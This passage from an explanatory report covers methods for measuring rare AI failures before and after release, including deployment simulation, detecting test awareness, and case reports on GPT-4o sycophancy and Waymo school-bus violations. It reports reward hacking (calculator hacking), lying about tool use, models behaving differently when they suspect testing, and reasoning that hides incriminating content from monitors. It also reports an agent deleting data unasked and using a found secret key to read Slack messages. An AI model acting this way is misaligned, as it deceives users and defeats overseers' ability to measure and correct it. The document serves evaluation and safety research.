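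Importance sampling can also save a lot of work on ordinary tests that models almost always pass. A test with randomly chosen questions would need about 100 million of them to measure an error rate of 0.01% with a relative standard error of 1%. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports relative standard errors of about 1% for error rates between 0.01% and 0.1%, after a program learned from a small number of trials which inputs tend to cause failures.

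One objection is that the method works by causing many failures. This is harmless when the failure is a wrong answer in a test, but Schwarzer and Niekum point out that severe failures could be dangerous even during evaluation. This might be the case for an AI agent with access to real systems. Forecasts can instead be based on close calls, which doesn't require the failure to happen.

### Rare answers to a single prompt

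The same correction can estimate the elicitation probability of one prompt, the step that takes a lot of computation in the forecasts by Jones and colleagues. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled answers from a copy of a model that had been altered and was more likely to give harmful answers. If the copy is ten times as likely as the original to write a particular answer, each sample of that answer counts as a tenth of a sample.

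When only the most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests was counted, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 answers per request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74%. The new method for estimating the probability of a harmful answer matched estimates from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. It requires access to the model's internal workings, and an AI judge decides which answers are harmful, so the judge's mistakes carry over into the estimates.

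Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harmful answers. Even small changes in wording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A low probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the probability will be low when the next user asks the same thing in different words.

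The researchers then used 30% of the reworded prompts to predict the worst results among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. But they split the prompts randomly, so most of the 70% were rewordings of requests that also appeared in the 30%. The result shows that a sample of wordings can represent other wordings of the same requests, but it doesn't test whether the predictions hold when deployment brings an entirely new kind of request.

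### Closing in on a failure in stages

Another method estimates how often rare failures occur by working through a series of more common events. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) used it to estimate how often models produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power. The method needs only prompts and answers, so it also works on commercial models whose inner workings are secret.

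In one run, researchers estimated how often a random prompt would make Claude Sonnet 4.6 write an answer of at least 20,000 tokens. They sent it 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, all of at least 878 tokens. They then made small changes to these prompts, accepting only changes that kept the answer at least that long, until they had a new set of 1,000. They repeated the process twice, which raised the minimum length to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118. In the last set, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens. Each of the three cuts kept a tenth of the prompts, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The run took 3,700 answers. In four comparisons on more common failures, the method's average estimates agreed with those from random sampling.

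The prompts in this experiment did not resemble real requests. A program assembled them from tokens chosen with the help of a small language model, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of those sent to Claude. When Eshra and colleagues used a different small model to help choose the tokens, the estimated failure rate for the same tested model changed by up to a factor of 100.

They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates in real use. Deployment simulation, which replays the openings of real conversations with a new model, is much closer to real use. But a replay of practical size contains too few examples of the rarest failures to measure how often they happen.

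## Measurements on real conversations before and after release

A random sample of real conversations can contain situations that no rater or tester thought of, because the situations come from users. Companies can use such samples before a release to see how a new model would have answered the same users, and after the release to look for faults that testing missed.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

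OpenAI published its method, deployment simulation, in June 2026. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. A program picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next answer.
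3. An automated audit searches these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. The researchers add any new kinds to their list and write instructions for a grader, a language model that labels answers, for each kind. They then freeze the instructions. The share of answers that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders label real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

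Suppose a user asked the old model how long cooked chicken keeps, and then how to store garlic oil. The replay includes the exchange about chicken and the question about garlic oil, but the new model answers that question instead of the old model.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after a program had removed identifying details. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in the versions that reason before answering. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content or the treatment of vulnerable users, such as harassment or reinforcing a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool or claiming to be working in the background.

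Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The team registered a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release, then improved the replay and registered a second set on April 20, the day before it first looked at the outcomes. For the older models, the team ran the method retrospectively.

### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI already had a test for harmful content, made up of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on nine kinds of harmful content across three releases. In 13 cases, the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change in 12 of these (92%), and the existing test in 7 (54%). Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of such changes.

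Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts were about extremism. None of the models failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, but the real rate rose, fell and rose again. The hard prompts apparently lacked whatever led the models to produce extremist content in real use. The simulation got 8 of the 14 smaller changes right and the hard prompts got 9, so neither method did much better than chance on these.

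To predict whether a rate would rise or fall, the researchers compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, so errors common to both replays cancelled out. Such errors could be large. For harassment, the replay rates were 37.6 cases per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, while the real rates were 56.0 and 63.4.

Forecasting the rate itself is therefore harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 answers.

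| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating as fact what its own reasoning doubts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Forbidden sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
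| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Before the release, the forecast correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

A much cheaper forecast is that nothing will change, so that GPT-5.4 misbehaves exactly as often as GPT-5.2 did. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat this assumption, and it did not. Their score gives each forecast a penalty,

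penalty = −q × ln p − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

where p is the forecast rate and q the real one. The penalty is smallest when p equals q. An error by a given factor costs more for common faults than for rare ones, so a few common faults can decide the average.

The simulation had the lower penalty for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average penalty was slightly higher. Its large gain on lying about tools and its large loss on fabricated facts (the first row of the table) almost cancelled out. Most of the remaining difference came from its loss on calculator hacking.

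A clerical error also affected the result. The registered plan gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. After the correction, the simulation went from slightly better than that assumption on average to slightly worse, and neither difference was statistically significant. The simulation beat the hard prompts on the same score, with a p-value of 0.047. However, the team doesn't treat this as a confirmed result, because it had corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes.

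When the real rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation came closer than the assumption of no change for 8 of 11 kinds, compared with 3 of 9 when the rate changed less. Developers most need to know about large changes, but before the release they see only the forecasts and can't tell which rates will change that much. Five forecasts implied that a rate would at least halve or double from GPT-5.2's real rate. Three of those rates moved in the predicted direction, but fabricated facts and calculator hacking, which were predicted to become rarer, became more common.

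### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, is when the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a high score in training without doing what the score was supposed to measure. A user who believes the model searched the web might trust its answer more, although it looked nothing up.

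A tester would have had little reason to write a test for calculator hacking before it happened. Williams and colleagues later found the behaviour by running their audit on replayed conversations, so the audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release had it been run then. The old conversations only had to contain the kinds of request that triggered calculator hacking in the new model, not examples of the hacking. This is the main advantage of replaying real traffic over collecting past failures, though the evidence here is a single success with a fairly common fault.

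For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a developer who trusted the forecast would have expected the rate to fall by about 85%, when it actually more than tripled.

To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the model and the mix of requests the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment, meaning the software and tools around the model. They also compared this replay with the original one, which used GPT-5.2's conversations, to measure the effect of the older requests. With a perfect environment, the largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the error on calculator hacking.

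Williams and colleagues suspect the behaviour was suppressed mainly because they ran the model through different software from what serves users, a problem they have since corrected. They don't show which difference was responsible. Still, a fault that involves a browser can easily depend on how the browser tool works, so a replay with the right request can still leave out part of the situation.

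The audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind of misbehaviour. The strength of this result depends on how many examples the audit needs to detect a new kind. The researchers assumed that it would detect any that appeared at least ten times among the 700,000 conversations. Misbehaviour with a frequency of 0.0029% would appear 20 times on average, and would have only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. At 100 million conversations a day, misbehaviour just below that frequency would still occur nearly 3,000 times daily. If the audit could detect a new kind from one example, the rule of three would give an upper limit on its frequency almost seven times lower.

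### Tests that look like tests

A test on the right topic can still fail to show how a model behaves with users if the model can distinguish the test from real use. For example, a model might check its facts about garlic oil carefully when the question looks like an exam, but less carefully when a user asks while planning a dinner. A hundred exam questions about garlic oil would then not measure how carefully the model checks its facts in the dinner conversation. OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment tests.

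Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify complete transcripts as tests or real use. The tests ranged from competition mathematics and coding to scenarios designed to bring out scheming. The model labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each type of test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones.

The giveaways were mostly plain features of format, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it misclassified as tests largely came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments. So the experiment partly measures how little traditional tests resemble ordinary requests, which would be a weakness in the tests even if models never detected it.

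A detector that reads the transcript afterwards can show that the clues are there, but not that the tested model noticed them. The researchers therefore also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that it was undergoing an alignment test. They found such remarks in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of the alignment tests, depending on the type of test. Broader reasoning about graders or monitoring appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of the alignment tests. For replayed conversations, each measure was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real use.

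### Replaying agents

The replay is much harder when the model is an agent that edits files and sends network requests. One task can involve hundreds of such actions. If the new model acted on live systems, the test could cause the damage it was meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has a second language model simulate the tools' results.

Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to its agent Codex. A third model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same task and had to pick the real one. At first it mistook the simulated ending for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool results and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. This is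 a large improvement, though a simulation that fools one language model may still differ from reality in ways that affect another.

In September 2026, OpenAI used the method on a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks, the model took 34 actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In another case, a user asked it to investigate duplicate notifications, and it found a service's secret access key and used it to read Slack messages. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took 73 such actions.

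That is about half as many serious faults, but two other findings make the comparison less reliable. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed this awareness in writing, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, but this exclusion misses cases where a model suspected a test without writing so. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and in separate tests Astra's reasoning was less likely than earlier models' to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop could therefore reflect faults that became harder to detect.

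The replay had also become less realistic. The judge mistook Astra's simulated endings for real ones 42.6% of the time. OpenAI considers this figure more informative about awareness of being tested than the comparison with the original traffic, which came from several different models.

According to a reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one thing that makes models suspect a test is when tools return errors or files have changed since the model last read them. Such errors and changes happen in real use as well as in replays. According to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures also often lead to misaligned behaviour. An agent may therefore be most likely to go wrong at times when it is also most likely to think it is being tested.

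### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't run these replays, because companies keep users' conversations private. The obvious substitute is WildChat, a public set of conversations, but it dates from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three of OpenAI's models write new final answers for 100,000 of its conversations, then compared the new answers' rates of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT.

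Estimates from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's own recent conversations. Estimates from WildChat also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but it would be a poor basis for a decision about any single fault.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. Given WildChat prompts, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking at close to its real-world rate, although WildChat's users had been talking to much older models. But prediction errors were about 37 times as large for six faults connected with tools and longer tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished work, as for the other faults. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure,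 since 95% of all predictions were within a factor of 11 of the real-world rate.

WildChat's contents help explain this. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Few of its users could have asked for the long tasks that people now give to agents.

Outsiders also can't normally read a model's full reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning from the graders raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, which makes sense because a confident wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

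Sheahan and Carroll then tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, which targets high-stakes misbehaviour. The two rankings of these 11 models were nearly identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Behaviour in ordinary chats may help predict behaviour in extreme situations, or Petri's overall score may depend largely on common weaknesses, such as giving in to users too easily. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. If the second is, a good rank on either test is weak evidence about rare, serious failures.

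Only OpenAI could check how well WildChat works as a substitute, because only OpenAI could compare it with the real rates. WildChat consists of conversations with OpenAI's older models, so it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well. To learn about faults in live traffic, outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, sets out what the company will report and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months.

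### Finding unknown faults after release

Once a model is in use, people's reactions can reveal faults that nobody had listed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for them. A language model looks for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse. It then checks whether something ChatGPT did wrong could explain the change, and quotes the evidence. Finally, a program groups similar cases.

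In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro, a small program that runs inside the spreadsheet, to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows without asking or making a backup. The user came back surprised and annoyed that all the data was gone. A rater who saw only the request and the code could easily have approved it. The beekeeper whose Polish script deletes the wrong readings might react the same way, and the search might find that case too because it covers several languages.

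The method can also find faults that no single answer shows. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row by offering to take the next step instead of taking it, until the user told it to stop. The method finds some failures partly by luck. ChatGPT helped one user write increasingly intense pleas to another person for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The search flagged the conversation only because it misclassified the distress in those messages as the user's own.

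Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's specification. Reviewers would therefore find violations more often in these conversations, but most violations occur in others. For example, if the mood worsened in 5% of conversations, those conversations would contain only about 10% of all violations (2 × 5 / (2 × 5 + 95)).

Sheahan also checked the judges against human experts on a set with extra examples of bad behaviour. As a judge, GPT-5 found more of the real faults and raised fewer false alarms than OpenAI's older models o3 and o1, and its severity estimates were closer to the experts'. When the judges compared models, they found differences that users had already described, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. This is more reassuring about faults that people notice and complain about than about faults they don't.

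Anthropic studies usage with a system called Clio, which it described in December 2024. Anthropic's model Claude summarises each conversation without private details. A program groups similar summaries, and Claude describes each group, so analysts can look for patterns without reading anyone's messages. To protect individuals, Clio discards groups with too few users or conversations. This also hides every kind of request that appears only once, such as a lone beekeeper's, and those are the kinds that the Good-Turing estimate counts.

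### Harms, users and uses that escape measurement

A user's mood is a poor guide to harm when the harmful answer is pleasant. Someone who is wrongly told that garlic oil keeps in the cupboard thanks the chatbot and leaves, and may never connect a later illness with the advice. Flattery can improve the user's mood, so a search for worsening moods would tend to miss the flattery that made OpenAI withdraw its GPT-4o update. The user's mood also doesn't reveal harm to someone else unless the user is upset too.

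Deployment simulation doesn't depend on users' reactions, but it counts only what its graders check for. Bad advice about garlic oil fits none of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour if it is an honest mistake. The audit for new faults might miss it too, because it is designed to find misaligned behaviour. Comparing the forecast with the real rate wouldn't reveal these missed failures, since the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses nine cases in ten both before and after release, the forecast can still look accurate.

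Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' products that run on OpenAI's models. The forecasts for ChatGPT therefore don't cover a parent who sends a photograph of a medicine bottle, or a patient who uses a clinic's own chatbot. People may also choose Temporary Chats for the subjects they find most sensitive, and if so, the sample would contain too few conversations about those subjects.

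Old conversations also can't show what people will ask once a model can do more. Users rarely bring a model tasks they know it can't handle, and new tools or events in the news can suddenly change what they ask for. The rates of many faults varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI was also adjusting the models' instructions during that time. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling from the latest weeks, which should help with gradual changes but not with sudden ones.

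Each replay also covers only one answer from the new model. If that model tends to praise a business plan a little more warmly every time, a replay of the fortieth answer in a conversation still includes 39 earlier answers from the older model. Simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. Those forecasts concerned faults that a grader can see in one answer, so the experiments provide little evidence about faults that build up slowly.

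The last limit is sample size. OpenAI doesn't expect the method, at the scale of its experiments, to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a replay of a million conversations. Williams and colleagues propose using importance sampling to estimate how common such faults are, but someone would still have to guess which conversations to oversample.

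## Case reports from chatbots and driverless cars

A case report traces an observed failure back to a cause. It can show which tests a product passed, who had doubts and which change triggered the fault, none of which appears in a failure rate.

### A flattering update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. It did so in ordinary conversations, without any rare request or attack. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI gives its account of how the update got through its checks.

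OpenAI had run automated tests of the model's personality, general usefulness, and skills such as mathematics and coding. Its safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. In-house experts had talked to the model, and a small number of users had tried it.

The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like the new model. Some experts felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but some were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, and the company's written specification discouraged sycophancy, but no launch test measured it. The company went ahead because of the good test and trial results, despite the experts' vague unease.

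OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, and by Sunday it could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's background instructions to curb the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A fault that affected one conversation in a million would have been much harder to spot in a weekend.

OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the flattery, although each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

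An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below a candid one, while the signal from users' ratings scores it 2 points above. If the ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer's advantage is

2w − (1 − w) = 3w − 1

When w is 0.20, the candid answer wins by 0.40. Two changes might each raise w by 0.08. With either one alone, the candid answer still wins by 0.16, but with both, w is 0.36 and the flattering answer wins by 0.08. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though testing each change separately showed no problem.

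OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It reports no results from retraining the model with one change removed at a time, so it is unclear how much each change contributed.

Of the four ways a case can escape, this was mainly the one where people see a problem but don't recognize it. The users in the trial saw the flattery and liked it, just as raters might like the bad advice about garlic oil. A larger trial would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the fault. Some of the harm may also build up over many replies. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

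According to OpenAI, people had also begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and the company hadn't made this a main focus of its safety work. Flattery does more damage in these conversations, for example when someone is thinking of leaving a spouse, than in routine tasks such as work on a spreadsheet.

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to let behaviour and personality problems block a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions.

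### Goblins

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include those words in the search. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen 175% since the release, and its use of "gremlin" 52%. The models were using the words in metaphors. The increase seemed harmless until a much larger one followed with GPT-5.4.

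The second investigation found that the habit was concentrated in Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality instructed to use playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many mentions of goblins as other responses (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5).

The researchers then compared answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward signal was meant only to encourage the Nerdy style, but it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

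OpenAI applied that reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them. If goblin mentions had risen from 10 to 50 per 10,000 answers with the instructions, for instance, they might have risen from 1 to 5 without them. OpenAI also describes a loop that can spread such a habit. Some rewarded answers contain the habit, the model then produces it more often, and developers reuse some of the model's answers as examples in later training. A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspicious numbers of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

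The parallel rise is good evidence that the habit spread from Nerdy training to other answers, but it doesn't come from a controlled experiment. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and compare how often they mention goblins in ordinary answers.

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had already started training GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4 despite never having a Nerdy setting. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding agent, Codex, to suppress these mentions.

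The fault was visible only across many answers. A rater would have no reason to reject an answer because of one "little goblin", and a tester would have had little reason to count the word before the habit appeared. The same was true of calculator hacking, which also began with GPT-5.1. Testing a feature only where it is switched on isn't enough either, because a third of the mentions of goblins came from responses that didn't involve the Nerdy feature.

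Mentions of goblins are easy to count. If the same process had taught the model to sound slightly too certain, there would have been no unusual word to count, and users would have found it hard to distinguish the habit from ordinary confidence.

### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, after reports of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises, OpenAI acknowledged in a post called *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards worked more reliably in short, common exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training could degrade as a conversation grew. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned wanting to die, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules.

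Longer conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. If each answer in a sensitive conversation has a 0.1% chance of breaking the rules, the chance of at least one bad answer is 0.5% after five answers and 18% after 200 (1 − 0.999^200). If the chance per answer rises to 1% after the hundredth answer, the chance of at least one bad answer in 200 becomes 67%. To separate the effect of length from the effect of weakening safeguards, a developer has to measure the failure rate per answer at different points in a conversation.

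Short test conversations can't reveal the second effect. Conversations in the NVIDIA campaign and most public collections are short on average, so long conversations about a crisis are probably a simple coverage gap, with few or none in the sample. They can also fail cumulatively, with each reply going only a little further than the one before.

OpenAI reported progress in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Using a new test built from realistic scenarios in which models were likely to fail, it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in longer conversations. This suggests that the weakness is at least partly fixable. Because OpenAI chose hard cases, the failure rate in ordinary long conversations could be much lower than the rate on this test. The test also doesn't measure how the models behave in conversations longer or stranger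 than those it contains.

Later work on real traffic doesn't settle the question. Deployment simulation replays only one answer per conversation, and a search for worsening moods can miss a person who is content with a delusion the chatbot encourages.

### Stopped school buses

Driverless cars meet rare situations on public roads, where cameras, police and regulators can document their failures. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the stop arm on the other side.

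A news report about this incident led the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), to open an investigation in October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists only that one incident. But the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week.

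In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December, the company traced the fault to a clash between two behaviours. The cars were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing, but also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Both features had existed for some time without causing this problem. Then a software release dated August 20 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After a car stopped for a bus, the software would sometimes class it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on to clear the way.

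Waymo had considered school buses but seems to have missed the combination of a stopped bus and a car that wrongly classifies itself as being in the way, like the beekeeper's combination of Polish and Bash. Waymo's filing doesn't describe the tests that the August release had passed. Even coverage-driven testing would have caught the fault only if engineers had listed that misclassification as a feature to vary. Two reasonable rules also conflicted, as in the case of the tenant's letter about the boiler.

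Waymo's own monitoring found the event that the company later identified as the first, also dated September 22. In October its engineers noticed that cars were passing school buses more often and identified the cause. The company installed a fix on all its cars between November 5 and 17, and filed the recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. It knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

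### After the fix

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally in Austin, Texas, where the school district has had cameras on all 519 of its buses since 2024. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district counted 24 violations by the middle of January 2026. Five occurred between November 5, when Waymo told the district that the updates were in place, and November 20. Some of those five may have involved cars that hadn't yet received the fix, but later violations can't have.

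In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a car park for a four-hour session with two of its cars. Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that it was collecting data on various light patterns and conditions, and reported "material improvement" since its update (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The district's transport director said two or three more violations followed the session. Waymo could record many views of flashing lights in a car park, but not the traffic around a bus on a busy street.

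One of the January violations had a different cause, according to preliminary findings in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus.

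The software had correctly stopped and requested help, but a worker gave the wrong answer. As with GPT-4o's flattery, someone saw the case and missed the problem. Fixing the rule about blocking other vehicles couldn't have prevented this mistake. The NTSB is still determining the probable cause, so the reason for the worker's mistake remains unknown.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that the NTSB also began looking into a March 25 incident in Austin. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

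Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the fix, so the fix didn't end the violations. It may still have reduced them, because the period after it was much longer. If 12 incidents occurred in the two months before the fix and 18 in the ten months after, 60% would have come after it, yet the monthly rate would have fallen from 6 to 1.8. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real numbers because NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post on the agency's filing.

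Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That would be a real improvement on the autumn of 2025. But the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation usually requires a camera or a witness.

Two later recalls concern other unusual road conditions. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that could enter freeway construction zones at speed, either because they didn't recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second explanation closely resembles the school bus fault, where the car also gave one sensible aim too much weight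 when another should have come first.

### How many miles would be enough

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how many test miles a developer would need to rule out such failures. Its simplest calculation amounts to the rule of three, with miles in place of prompts. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have no higher a rate, a developer would need 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million, miles without a death.

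Driverless cars will eventually be involved in deaths, and a developer may want to estimate the death rate instead of just setting an upper bound on it. The relative margin of error after x deaths is about 1.96/√x, so a margin of 20% requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At the death rate of human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

The table also includes RAND's figure for the miles needed to show that driverless cars are 20% safer than human drivers, as quoted in *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020). The test fleet is the one Kalra and Paddock imagined, with 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. The last column uses Waymo's pace in autumn 2025.

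| Aim, with 95% confidence | Miles | 100 test cars | Two million miles a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a death rate no higher than the human one, with no deaths | 275 million | 12.5 years | 2.6 years |
| Show a death rate 20% lower than the human one | 5 billion | about 230 years | 48 years |
| Measure the death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 85 years |

*Automated Driving System Safety* objects that such models rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't affect the first row, which doesn't use the curve. It also matters little for the other two rows, because they involve about 44 and 96 expected deaths, and Kalra and Paddock use the curve only above 30.

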